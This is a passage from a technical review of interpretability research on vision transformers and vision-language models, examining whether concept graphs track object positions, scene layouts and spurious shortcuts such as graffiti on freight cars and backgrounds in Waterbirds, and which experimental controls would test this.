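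Schaumlöffel and colleagues first trained linear classifiers to predict each token's place in the grid. In the vision transformers, this worked in early layers but hardly at all by the last ones. In the language models, accuracy started low and peaked around layer 12 or 13 in LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. They conclude that the language model rebuilds the layout. It can do so because the tokens arrive in order, row by row. In LLaVA's 24-column grid, for example, token 77 is always in row 3, column 5, counting from zero. A probe on the language model may therefore be detecting the order of the tokens, so its success isn't evidence that the vision transformer kept their positions.

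Shuffling the tokens before they enter the language model shows which tasks depend on token order. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with localization averaged over three thresholds for how closely a box must fit the object.

| Model | Task | Original order | Shuffled within the object | All tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Localization | 35.3 | 35.3 | 1.9 |
| | Classification | 58.1 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
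| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Localization | 47.0 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| | Classification | 65.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | Localization | 72.6 | 37.7 | 4.7 |
| | Classification | 83.3 | 83.2 | 81.2 |

Shuffling all the tokens almost eliminated localization but barely affected naming. A graph that sums over patches leaves out their positions, which might be correct for a language model that only has to name what is in the picture. This doesn't extend to the vision transformer, which processed the picture before the shuffling, with every patch in its proper place.

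Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that the models treat an object as a container, so that any region filled with the object's tokens counts as its extent, however the tokens are arranged. When they copied tokens from an object into the patches around it, the predicted boxes grew by about the right amount in all three models. Shuffling tokens within the object supports this view for LLaVA. InternVL lost nearly half its accuracy in that test, so the arrangement clearly matters there, although the paper describes the drop as slight.

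To find the attention heads responsible, they ran each model on a photograph and on a copy with the object painted out. They then transferred the activity of one head from the first run to the second. If P is the model's perplexity, which is higher when the correct answer seems less likely to the model, the head's contribution is

mediation fraction = (P_without − P_patched) / (P_without − P_with)

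For example, if perplexity is 10 without the object, 2 with it and 6 after the transfer, the head restores half the difference. Most heads scored close to zero. The important heads were mainly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL, and removing them damaged localization far more than removing unimportant heads. Removing the heads that mattered most for recognizing objects also damaged localization, which suggests that the models identify an object before they locate it.

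### Answering "left of" without a precise box

A model might need accurate boxes for two objects before it can say which is on the left. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested this with 614 photographs of household objects placed to the left or right of one another or of furniture, and in some cases in front or behind. They replaced the tokens over the object in question with an average token and repeated both tasks. The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-VL:

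| Tokens replaced | Object located | Relation correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| The object | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| The object and a border one token wide | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| The same number as in the row above, at random | 83.3% | 94.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a rough layout but not exact boundaries. They report the same pattern for LLaVA-1.5, but its smaller version answered only 24.8% of the four-way questions correctly before they removed anything. Guessing would give about 25%, so its accuracy could hardly fall.

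The result in Qwen could also have a simpler explanation, because these tests left the other object in place. If the only visible object is on the right, the missing one was probably on the left, and the block of average tokens may show where it was. Removing both objects would be a harder test. Liu and colleagues did find that accuracy fell most when they stopped the text tokens from attending to the objects' tokens in every layer, so the model does draw on those tokens.

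The order in which information becomes readable across Qwen's layers is consistent with the model comparing positions to work out spatial relations. A linear probe reads a token's place in the grid best at layer 10. Applying the model's own output step to its intermediate activity reveals the correct relation only after layer 19. But the probe locates patches, not objects, and a model can have both pieces of information without deriving one from the other.

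Liu and colleagues used the same kind of transfer between photographs with and without the object, and found that only two or three of the ten most important heads for boxes were also among the ten most important for relations. Removing the heads for boxes still lowered accuracy on relations considerably, so the tasks must share some of their computation. This design has a weakness for relations because the two photographs differ in whether the object is present. A head that carries only the information that a mug is present could therefore help to restore the answer to "is the mug to the left of the plate?".

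Assouel and colleagues avoided this problem in Qwen2-VL by transferring activity between the model's runs on two pictures of the same objects with their positions swapped. Only the arrangement differed, so any attention heads whose transferred activity changed the answer had to carry information about the arrangement. These heads were mostly in layers 18–21, just before the heads that retrieve an object's colour and shape. This is the best evidence that a model uses position to tell objects apart, although the task was to describe an object, not to name a spatial relation.

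All of these heads are in the language model. If the language model compares the positions of the cat and the dog, an accurate graph of the vision transformer would have no node for "left of". The graph would still need to show the two positions that the vision transformer passes to the language model, but summing over patches removes them.

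## Scenes and the objects that belong in them

A model will connect "stove" with "kitchen" whether it has learned that kitchens contain stoves or that photographs of kitchens do, so an arrow between the two in a concept graph doesn't show which fact it learned. To meet the third premise for scenes, a graph has to vary with a place's layout as well as its contents.

A model could recognise a kitchen by representing the place, with a stove standing against a wall and cupboards hanging above it. It could also add up familiar objects. In the simplest version of this second reading, the score for "kitchen" is

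score = w₁ · stove + w₂ · sink + w₃ · cupboard + …

Each object counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, and its weight w measures how strongly it indicates a kitchen. If the three weights are 2, 1.5 and 1, a picture with all three objects scores 4.5 wherever the objects are in the picture. If the model represents the place, the score also depends on something no single object supplies, such as the cupboards being above the stove.

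### Networks that learned only the names of scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, without any object labels. They erased objects from each photograph one at a time, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network no longer classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom photographs, but a wall remained in only 28% and a window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstore photographs.

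The additive reading fits the finding that a bed is almost enough for "bedroom." But the remaining objects stayed in their original places, so the bed's position could have mattered too.

Zhou and colleagues then asked online workers what the image regions that most activated each unit had in common. In the last convolutional stage, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. The number of units that detected an object correlated with how common the object was (0.54), and more strongly with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a type of scene (0.84). The network had therefore learned which objects distinguish scenes, not only which are common. A good set of weights in the additive formula would also reflect which objects distinguish scenes. Of the 256 units, 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the network may also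 use textures or parts.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether individual units affect the scene label by setting units to zero in a VGG-16 network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
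|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. Removing the 20 units most important to a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0% across all 365 scenes.

These ablations show that the network uses its object detectors to recognise scenes, but not whether it uses the objects' arrangement, because setting a unit to zero removes its activations at all 14 × 14 positions at once. Researchers could test this by shuffling each unit's activations across positions without changing their values. If accuracy on ski resorts did not drop, the later layers would probably be adding up objects regardless of where they appear.

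### Doors that appear only on buildings

Image generators provide better evidence about where things belong. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator that turns random numbers into an image and a second network that learns to distinguish these images from photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) intervened on generators for several kinds of scene. In a church generator, they found 20 units that cause doors to appear and set them to a high value at one location.

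Making this change on a building added a door whose size, orientation and style matched its surroundings. It worked especially well where there was already a window or brickwork. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door, so the later layers must have suppressed the change.

Doors, trees and sky all appear in photographs of churches, so co-occurrence alone can't explain why the generator adds doors in some places and not others. It has learned something about where doors go, but this could be a local rule, such as that doors occur beside brick, rather than a representation of the whole church. Trying to insert a door on a patch of brick in the sky would help distinguish the two.

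In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues also tried to remove objects from generated conference rooms. Switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that the generator treats some objects as essential to a scene. It may also use more units for them. One layer of their living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas, so removing 20 might leave enough to draw one.

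In the 2020 study, removing 20 tree units from a church generator reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator models more of the scene than is visible in the image. It might have computed the hidden wall in advance, or its later layers might have extended the surrounding wall into the gap. Either would require the generator to have learned what usually continues behind a tree.

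These findings about generators do not necessarily hold for vision transformers. Training directly penalises a generator for putting doors in the sky because the resulting images are unrealistic, but a classifier can label a church correctly without learning where doors belong.

### What one object reveals about its surroundings

If a model identifies a scene by adding up evidence from its objects, a single object should provide some of that evidence. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested this in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*. They replaced everything in each image except one object with grey, then asked two chat models to choose the scene. The test used 2,392 objects from eight kinds of scene.

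| Model | Full picture | Object only | Object only, any plausible scene accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 96.2% | 58.6% | 85.5% |
| InternVL-3.5 14B | 97.0% | 53.4% | 84.7% |

Guessing would give 12.5% in the first two columns. The models did best with objects that were specific to one kind of scene, common in it and large in the picture. Specificity had the strongest effect, and raising it by one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer in both models. One would expect this if objects contribute evidence according to how well they predict a scene.

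However, the vision transformer may supply only the object's identity, and the language model may have learned from text where such objects belong. When Vilas and colleagues replaced the picture with an uninformative average token and named the object in words, the two models chose a plausible scene 90% and 95% of the time, more often than they did with the picture.

The models' mistakes suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When LLaVA misidentified the object, it still named the exact scene in 41.8% of cases, and InternVL did so in 31.0%. The wrong options in the object test were things typical of the other scenes, so a model that inferred the scene from a wrong answer should often have got the scene wrong too. The models could have used a texture, such as bathroom tiles, without identifying the object.

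Vilas and colleagues edited the picture but did not intervene directly on the models' activations. They could partly read the correct scene's name from the image tokens, even in the language models' first layer. They also compared the object's tokens with and without the background. The average similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL, where 1 means the vectors' direction did not change. A feature that is active over a stove may therefore be responding to the room.

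*Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* makes the comparison without a language model. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) showed cut-out objects to vision models trained without labels and measured whether objects that often appear in the same photograph have similar representations. The paper distinguishes the backbone, which researchers normally keep after training, from the projection head, a few extra layers that they normally discard.

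For DINO, the rank correlation with co-occurrence in COCO photographs was 0.09 at the end of the backbone and 0.33 in the best layer of the head. The difference was much smaller with a larger collection of 1,002 categories (0.40 and 0.43). Aubret and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that matches different crops of one photograph. A concept graph of the backbone would leave out the head, where this effect is often strongest.

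Forks, knives and spoons appear in the same photographs, but they also look alike, which may explain some of the similarity. Matching pairs of objects on appearance would make the test stronger. In any case, similar representations for "fork" and "plate" contain no information about which side of the plate the fork is on.

### From fire to "angry"

The step from a stove to a kitchen resembles metonymy, in which one thing stands for something related to it. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* examines this kind of step for abstract concepts such as "angry", which an icon might convey with flames and an upset face. The paper trains transcoders on CLIP and DINOv2 and builds a graph for each icon, using the same edge formula as Chen and colleagues' single-image graphs.

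They ranked the nodes by tracing credit back from the class score. If "fire" and "face" have edges of 3 and 1 into "angry", three quarters of the credit for "angry" goes to "fire" and one quarter to "face". Each share is then split among that node's own inputs in the same way. Most of the credit in CLIP went to early and middle layers. Colours and simple shapes dominated throughout, but objects and abstract concepts had a larger share in later layers.

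To test the graphs, the researchers added random noise to features on the paths with the most credit. At one of the higher noise levels, disturbing the features that carried half of the credit reduced the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold. The same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. The selected features therefore matter for the prediction, whether or not they are labeled correctly.

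The feature names are less reliable. A language model listed the things visible in icons for each abstract concept, and the features in that concept's graphs got their labels from that list, so every node in a graph for "angry" has a name that came from icons for "angry". When people judged 300 links between such names and their targets, they found a specific relation in 74.6% of the cases they could decide, compared with 22.9% for mismatched pairs. Randomly chosen features with labels from the same list might also score well, so they would make a better control.

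The paper also argues that co-occurrence doesn't explain the circuits, because a concept's importance in a graph barely correlated with how often its name appeared beside the target word in training captions (0.07 to 0.08 on average). But captions omit much of what images show, and if many images captioned with "angry" contain flames that the caption doesn't mention, CLIP could learn the association from the images. The result therefore makes a text-only explanation less likely, but doesn't test co-occurrence in the images.

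The icons have little background, and the method averages activations over patches. The study therefore supports the idea that familiar objects lead to a broader concept, but it can't show whether their layout contributes.

### Layout without familiar scenes

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, instead used scenes in which no object has an expected place. They placed 6 to 12 coloured shapes at random in a three-dimensional space and showed views of it to Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Probes on the language models' layers identified colour and shape almost perfectly but recovered position only partly.

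To isolate position, Wang and Gao treat an object's activation as a sum:

activation = identity + position + remainder

If a red cube appears at random places in many scenes, averaging its activations cancels the position parts and leaves the identity. The researchers removed the directions that encode identity from each object's activation. In the middle layers, what remained followed the physical layout of the scene, and they report that it causally controls the models' spatial answers. Because the objects were placed at random, this is good evidence of layout information that doesn't depend on familiar combinations.

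The models may not use that information reliably. Swapping the objects' colours changed 41.0% of the answers about which objects were closer, nearly as many as scrambling their positions, which changed 48.6%. Wang and Gao conclude that colour interferes with spatial judgements. But if a question refers to "the red cube", swapping the colours can change which object that is, so even a perfect model would change some answers. The share of answers that became wrong would be more informative.

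Some layout information also lies outside the objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that information about the order of objects is spread across background tokens, including in tests with 15 realistic backgrounds. A graph that kept only the tokens over the stove and the sink could leave this information out.

### Ordinary, jumbled and in the wrong place

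The two readings make different predictions when the same kitchen objects appear in an ordinary arrangement, in a jumble and in a forest.

| Picture | The model adds up objects | The model represents the place | What researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kitchen | "Kitchen" | "Kitchen" | Scene labels, but both readings predict success |
| Jumbled kitchen | Same score as before | Lower score, or an internal sign of disorder | Shuffled patches, mainly in pictures of single objects |
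| Kitchen objects in a forest | A compromise between "kitchen" and "forest" | "Forest", with the objects registered as out of place | Whether models still recognise the object |

The closest tests of jumbled scenes cut photographs into tiles and shuffle them. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that DeiT, a vision transformer, kept more of its ImageNet accuracy on shuffled images than convolutional networks did. *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* (2024) reports that a ViT-B/16 also stayed fairly close to its normal accuracy of 81.07% under many kinds of shuffling. These results favour the idea that models add up the parts of an image regardless of their arrangement, but ImageNet labels mostly name objects rather than scenes, and small tiles cut the objects into pieces. A better test would keep the objects whole and move them, for example by putting a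 kitchen's stove and sink in impossible places.

None of these studies rearranges whole objects in a familiar scene and measures the effect on the model's scene label. Such a test would need a control in which the objects are cut out and pasted back in place, because the pasted edges alone could lower the score. It should also measure more than the label, because a model might represent the disorder and still answer "kitchen". Similarly, *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, which used generated scenes and human observers, suggests that the objects that make a scene look authentic are not always the ones that help people categorise it.

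Researchers have tested more directly how putting an object in the wrong scene affects recognition. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, VGG-16's accuracy fell by 27% when objects such as a hatchet were moved from a fitting scene to an unfitting one, compared with 13% to 14% for humans in earlier experiments. Vilas and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, ORIC, in which chat models were worse at recognising misplaced objects and reported expected objects that were absent.

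These errors show that surroundings influence recognition, but not which reading is right, since people also make more mistakes with misplaced objects. A better test would look for a signal that responds to a toaster in a bathroom and a surfboard in a kitchen, but not to either object in its usual place. The closest result is the suppression of doors in the church generator, but that is a different kind of network.

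For scenes, published concept graphs meet the third premise only weakly. They can contain different objects for a kitchen and a street, but nobody has shown that they change with the layout of either. Comparing graphs for ordinary and jumbled kitchens would help to show whether the method misses layout information that the model uses. It would be missing it if jumbling lowered the model's score but left the graph unchanged.

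## Telling a representation of the world from a correlation in the data

The fourth premise of the argument for concept graphs requires nodes and edges to keep tracking objects, positions and scenes when things appear in unusual combinations. Ordinary photographs contain few of these combinations, so a feature can seem to detect one thing while responding mainly to another.

### A boat detector that mostly detects water

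In an invented example, a sparse feature has an average activation of 0.9 on pictures of a boat on water, 0.3 on a boat on a street, 0.5 on water alone and 0.1 on pictures with neither. In the collection that researchers use to name the feature, 95% of the boat photographs show water, as do 5% of the others. The feature's average activation is then

boats: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

other photographs: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12

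With averages this far apart, most people would name the feature "boat".

A crossed design gives a different result. It pairs each value of one factor with each value of the other and weights all four combinations equally. Adding a boat raises the activation by 0.4 on water and by 0.2 away from it, an average of 0.3. Adding water raises it by 0.6 when there is a boat and by 0.4 when there isn't, an average of 0.5. The feature responds to both, but more to water.

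The table compares it with three simpler features, using the same collection.

| Feature responds to | Boat on water | Boat on a street | Water alone | Neither | Average on boats | Average on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, mostly water | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Boats only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Water only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Boats on water only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

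Averages hardly distinguish a feature that doesn't respond to boats from one that doesn't respond to water. Adding more photographs in the same proportions wouldn't change the averages. Researchers have to look separately at photographs of boats away from water, which make up only about fifty of every thousand ordinary boat photographs.

The edges of a graph have the same problem. If the first feature became a node called "boat", a strong edge from "ripples" to "boat" could accurately record the computation, but a reader would conclude that the model infers boats from ripples, when it may only be using ripples to detect water.

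### Known shortcuts in published graphs

Vision models often depend on an object's surroundings. *Trust through Transparency* (Moayeri, 2025) presents evidence from purpose-built benchmarks that reliance on spurious correlations is pervasive, and mentions image classifiers that fail to recognise an otter out of water. Low accuracy on unusual pictures reveals this kind of dependence but not the cue behind it, which a concept graph might identify.

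The graphs in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* link "graffiti" to "freight car" and "bird feeder" to "hummingbird", but Neuhaus and co-authors had already reported both shortcuts in 2023, after a large-scale search of ImageNet. The paper's seven classes came from the same search. For each class, the paper selects one photograph that contains the known shortcut, and it reports that the graphs consistently included that shortcut.

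A small graph can evidently contain a shortcut that the model relies on, but a check against known answers doesn't measure how many unknown shortcuts people would miss or how many harmless nodes they would suspect. Researchers could estimate both by mixing the seven classes with others that have no known shortcut and not telling the people reading the graphs which are which.

### A rule for finding shortcuts automatically

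Chen and colleagues want to find shortcuts without a person inspecting each graph. For a class such as "freight car", they first identify the target concept, the one that most influences the class score. Then, using photographs of the class, they compare the weight of each earlier concept's connection to the target concept with how often the two are active on the same photograph.

A concept with a high weight counts as causal if its co-activation is also high, and as spurious if its co-activation is low. A concept with high co-activation but a low weight counts as non-discriminative, meaning that it is common in the class but the model doesn't rely on it.

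This seems to reverse the usual definition of a shortcut. The residual replacement study describes spurious correlations as features that frequently co-occur with the target class but have no causal relation to it, and models usually learn a shortcut because it was frequent in training. Chen and colleagues reconcile the two definitions by referring to an "unbiased environment", in which graffiti would seldom accompany freight cars.

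The rule therefore depends on which photographs represent that environment. Chen and colleagues combine ImageNet with two other annotated collections, LVIS and Visual Genome, to avoid the bias of any single one. But the supervised vision transformer in this test was trained on ImageNet, so the reference set can include the same photographs from which it learned the shortcut.

Suppose graffiti appears on 20% of ImageNet's 1,300 or so freight cars and on 2% of 200 freight cars from the other collections. In the combined set, 264 of 1,500 photographs show graffiti, or 17.6%, which is close to ImageNet's own rate and almost nine times the rate in the other collections. Leaving ImageNet out of the reference set would fit the definition better but would leave fewer photographs to count.

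The rule makes most sense for cues that are uncommon within a class but even rarer outside it. Suppose again that 20% of freight cars have graffiti, that 0.1% of other photographs do, and that one photograph in a thousand shows a freight car. A million photographs then contain 200 freight cars with graffiti and 999 other pictures with graffiti. About one in six pictures with graffiti shows a freight car, compared with one in a thousand overall. Graffiti would therefore help a classifier identify freight cars even though most of them have none, and researchers would expect to see a high weight with low co-activation.

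Shortcuts that nearly always accompany an object have a different pattern. The first row of the table is Chen and colleagues' result, and the other rows are invented.

| Concept and class | Weight | Co-activation | Name under the rule | What the concept is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Graffiti", freight car | High | Low | Spurious | Not part of the object |
| "Water", boat | High | High | Causal | Surroundings |
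| "Mast", boat | High | Low | Spurious | A part that only some boats have |
| "Hull", boat | High | High | Causal | A part that nearly all boats have |

The rule gives water and the hull the same label because weight and frequency alone aren't enough to distinguish something that always appears with an object from a part the object always has. It also gives a mast and graffiti the same label.

Chen and colleagues attribute high raw weights between rarely co-active features to interference, which is why their general graph multiplies weights by co-activation. The rule for shortcuts flags this same pattern. If it uses the raw weights, it may pick out two unrelated features whose vectors happen to overlap. Using the reweighted ones would tend to make it miss rare shortcuts, because its measure of reliance would then fall when features are seldom active together.

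Ablating each candidate and measuring the class score would separate real shortcuts from interference. The two examples agree with earlier findings, which is encouraging, but judging the rule's accuracy would require testing everything it selects over many classes, including concepts nobody expected.

*ConceptScope* (2025) uses sparse features to describe bias in image collections. It separates concepts that are essential for recognising a class from context concepts, which often accompany the class but are not necessary. For a sea turtle, the shell is essential, while beaches and underwater scenes are context. *ConceptScope* marks a context concept as a bias if the concept correlates strongly with particular classes, as beaches do with sea turtles.

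This would put water and the hull in different groups. But the distinction depends on a measure of semantic relevance, which comes from knowledge of what boats are rather than from the counts. It also describes the photographs rather than the model trained on them, which may or may not rely on the bias.

### Removing the graffiti feature

If a feature such as "graffiti" is a shortcut for recognising freight cars, removing it should make the model less likely to mistake graffiti for a freight car, without making it worse at recognising real ones. In the residual replacement study, researchers ablated one such feature for each class and measured how well the class score then separated photographs of the real object from photographs of the shortcut alone. They used AUC, the probability that a random photograph of the object scores higher than a random photograph of the shortcut.

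| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| After ablation | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Ablating one feature, identified from one photograph, reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.6% to 9.6%. This was about four fifths of the gain from SpuFix, the method of Neuhaus and co-authors, which analyses the whole training set for each class. The feature therefore seems to play a similar role across the class.

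A large drop in accuracy on the seven classes would barely change the accuracy figure, because it covers all thousand ImageNet classes. The seven make up 0.7% of the images, so a ten-point drop in each would lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 points. The figure does show that removing the features did little damage to the other classes, but accuracy on the seven classes would be a better test of whether the model still recognises freight cars.

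A higher AUC also doesn't prove that the model now relies on the object. If losing "graffiti" made the model depend more on "tracks", it would separate the two sets of pictures just as well, because photographs of graffiti on walls contain no railway tracks. Researchers would need photographs of empty tracks and of freight cars in unusual places to detect this.

Another useful comparison would be to ablate a different node from the same graph, such as "container". If that feature represents part of a freight car, removing it should lower the AUC. Without this comparison, we cannot rule out that weakening any feature that contributes to the class score would produce some of the improvement.

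### Waterbirds on land

The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and co-authors introduced in 2019, comes closer to a crossed design. Its photographs show landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, which makes four groups. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) reports that the bird and background disagree in only 5% of the training images, while the test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds.

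An average weighted by the training proportions can hide a serious failure. If a model is right on 98% of the matched pictures and 48% of the mismatched ones, this average is 95.5%, but its accuracy on a balanced set is 73%. Researchers therefore usually report accuracy on the worst group, which is often waterbirds on land.

Chen and colleagues used their single-image graphs to remove the influence of the background. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer of CLIP and extracted one graph from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They reasoned that concepts in both graphs help to identify birds, while concepts in only one are background cues. They then set each background concept to its mean activation.

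This reasoning may fail because most training images with a water background show a waterbird. A concept for webbed feet could therefore appear only in the water graph, and the method would then remove it as if it were part of the background. Extracting each graph from equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds would avoid the problem.

The results cover two of the four groups:

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
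|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The improvement on waterbirds is 23 points, 11 points better than SpLiCE, an earlier method in which people choose land-related concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" to remove. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues removed the same number of concepts, chosen at random from the highly active ones.

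The random baseline rules out the idea that removing any active concepts would help. But it also moved both groups strongly towards the answer "landbird", so an ablation can change the overall balance between the two answers without targeting the background. Chen and colleagues' own ablation may have shifted the balance towards "waterbird". The groups they report can't exclude this, because both explanations predict the same changes on land:

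| Group | If the model relies less on the background | If it answers "waterbird" more often |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy falls |
| Waterbirds on land | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Landbirds on water | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| Waterbirds on water | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy rises |

The small loss on landbirds doesn't show whether the classifier improved or only its decision threshold moved. If its scores for the two groups on land roughly follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold until accuracy on waterbirds reaches 71% would lower accuracy on landbirds from 98% to about 93%, slightly below the reported 95%. Moving it the other way until accuracy on waterbirds falls to 22% would raise accuracy on landbirds to 99.7%, almost exactly the result for random concepts. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the two extra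 points could be a real improvement or an effect of the assumption. Accuracy on landbirds over water would be much more informative.

The shortcut may also come mainly from the linear classifier. *From What to How* (2025) finds that classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings are less robust to a dataset's spurious correlations than classifying images by comparing them with text. CLIP could represent the bird and the background separately, and the classifier could still use both because both predicted the label in training. In that case, a poor score for waterbirds on land would be weak evidence that CLIP confuses the bird with the background.

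Li and colleagues edited concepts on the same collection with their ViSAE toolbox. In their example, the four leading concepts for a photograph of a waterbird were "bird" at 7.09, "water" at 3.90, "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. The model answered "landbird" with 54% confidence. Raising "tree" and "rock" to 5 increased its confidence in "landbird" to 94%, and setting them to zero made it answer "waterbird" with 89% confidence.

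The model's answer clearly depends on the two land concepts in this picture. But "water" remained active after the edit, so the new answer may be correct because of another background cue. Setting "water" to zero as well would help show whether the bird itself is enough. If "water" responds to something about the bird, such as its bill, the label is misleading, and setting the concept to zero would remove evidence the model should use.

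Li and colleagues report that editing concepts improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2%. A general shift towards one answer could contribute to this gain, so the accuracy of all four groups matters.

### Seven kinds of failure

Li and colleagues also used ViSAE to compare the concepts in correctly and wrongly classified images, using 1,900 images from 38 classes. They sorted the failures into seven categories: background shortcuts, part-whole confusion, a missing key concept, spurious co-occurrence, misleading motion, age bias and colour bias.

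Each category's share corresponds to a whole number of the 38 classes, from two (5.3%) to nine (23.7%). Even if spurious co-occurrence and background shortcuts were the two largest categories, they would cover only 16 classes. On this account, most classes in the sample fail mainly for other reasons. Assigning one category per class is a simplification, though, since a model could misclassify one canoe because of its background and another because of its colour.

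In one case, the model classified a photograph of a canoe as "paddle", and the concepts that distinguished the failures included "holding", "people" and "water". The photograph may well contain a paddle. If so, the model could have recognised both objects and chosen the one the label didn't refer to. That would be a different kind of mistake from confusing them.

The comparison also finds concepts that accompany errors but may not cause them. For pictures of parallel bars that the model mistook for a high bar, these concepts include "gymnast", "flying" and "indoor". "Flying" might lead the model to the wrong answer, or the model might make this mistake more often when the gymnast's body hides one of the bars. Suppressing "flying" and checking whether the model then answers "parallel bars" would distinguish these explanations.

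### Controls and the explanations they exclude

No single control can establish that a feature represents an object. Each one excludes a particular alternative.

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed photographs or synthetic images | The feature follows the object's usual companion | Another cue still accompanies the object in every picture |
| Matching on size and distance | Large or nearby things score higher whatever they are | Differences in colour, texture or place in the frame |
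| Control task for a probe | The probe has memorised arbitrary labels | The probe reads a correlated cue |
| The same method on a random-weight model | The result comes from the pixels and the architecture alone | Training taught the model a shortcut |
| Combinations absent from the probe's training | The probe works only on familiar combinations | The vision model met those combinations in its own training |
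| Intervention with a predicted effect | The feature accompanies the output but doesn't affect it | A different feature would have had the same effect |

Crossed images are the most direct way to test the fourth premise, but they are hard to make well. Real photographs of boats on streets often show a trailer and the underside of the hull, so they differ from photographs of boats at sea in more than the water. Pasting boats onto new backgrounds keeps the boats the same but adds artificial edges. Researchers can control for these edges by cutting out every boat, including those they paste back onto water, so that the edges appear in both conditions. Computer-generated scenes allow more control, but a model trained on photographs may process them differently.

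A test of spatial structure has to vary the arrangement of objects as well as the scene, for example by swapping the cat and the dog in both a kitchen and a garden. The freight car and Waterbirds experiments test only whether an unwanted cue affects the label, so they don't show whether a graph tracks positions when the usual scenery is absent.

A probe can score well by memorising labels, and control tasks test for this. Researchers give the probe labels unrelated to the contents of the picture, for instance by tossing a coin to assign each of 500 object categories to group A or group B. Suppose a probe scores 90% on whether a scene is indoors and 85% on the coin-toss groups. It can evidently learn arbitrary assignments, so the 90% is weak evidence that the model represents the indoor-outdoor distinction in an easily read form. If it scores 55% on the groups instead, memorisation is a poor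 explanation for the 90%. A probe for boats that actually detects water would still pass this control, because water predicts boats in both its training and test photographs.

Comparing several kinds of probe is a related check. Singal's binding study, which also matched pairs of patches on distance and size, found that same-object probability in DINOv3 was 0.19 to 0.44 lower for distant patches than for close ones, depending on the probe.

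Testing a probe on combinations of object and background missing from its training data can show whether a failure comes from the probe or the model. Suppose researchers train a probe to recognise boats using boats on water and cars on streets, and it fails on boats on streets. The probe may have learned to detect water even though the tokens also encode the boat. Researchers could test this by training a new probe on boats and cars in both places. If the new probe works in places it wasn't trained on, the model has information about boats and the first probe relied on the background. If it also fails, the model may lack the information, or extracting it may take a more complex probe.

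Dictionaries need a similar check, because one trained on ordinary photographs might merge boats and water into a single feature. Researchers could train another on a balanced set and see whether separate features appear, which would help show whether the model or the dictionary combined them.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that attention mixes information between patches, so the patch where a feature is active often merely accompanies the cause of the activity. Their method traces an activation back to the input patches that drive it. Inserting these patches restored or suppressed features more effectively than inserting the patches where the features were most active.

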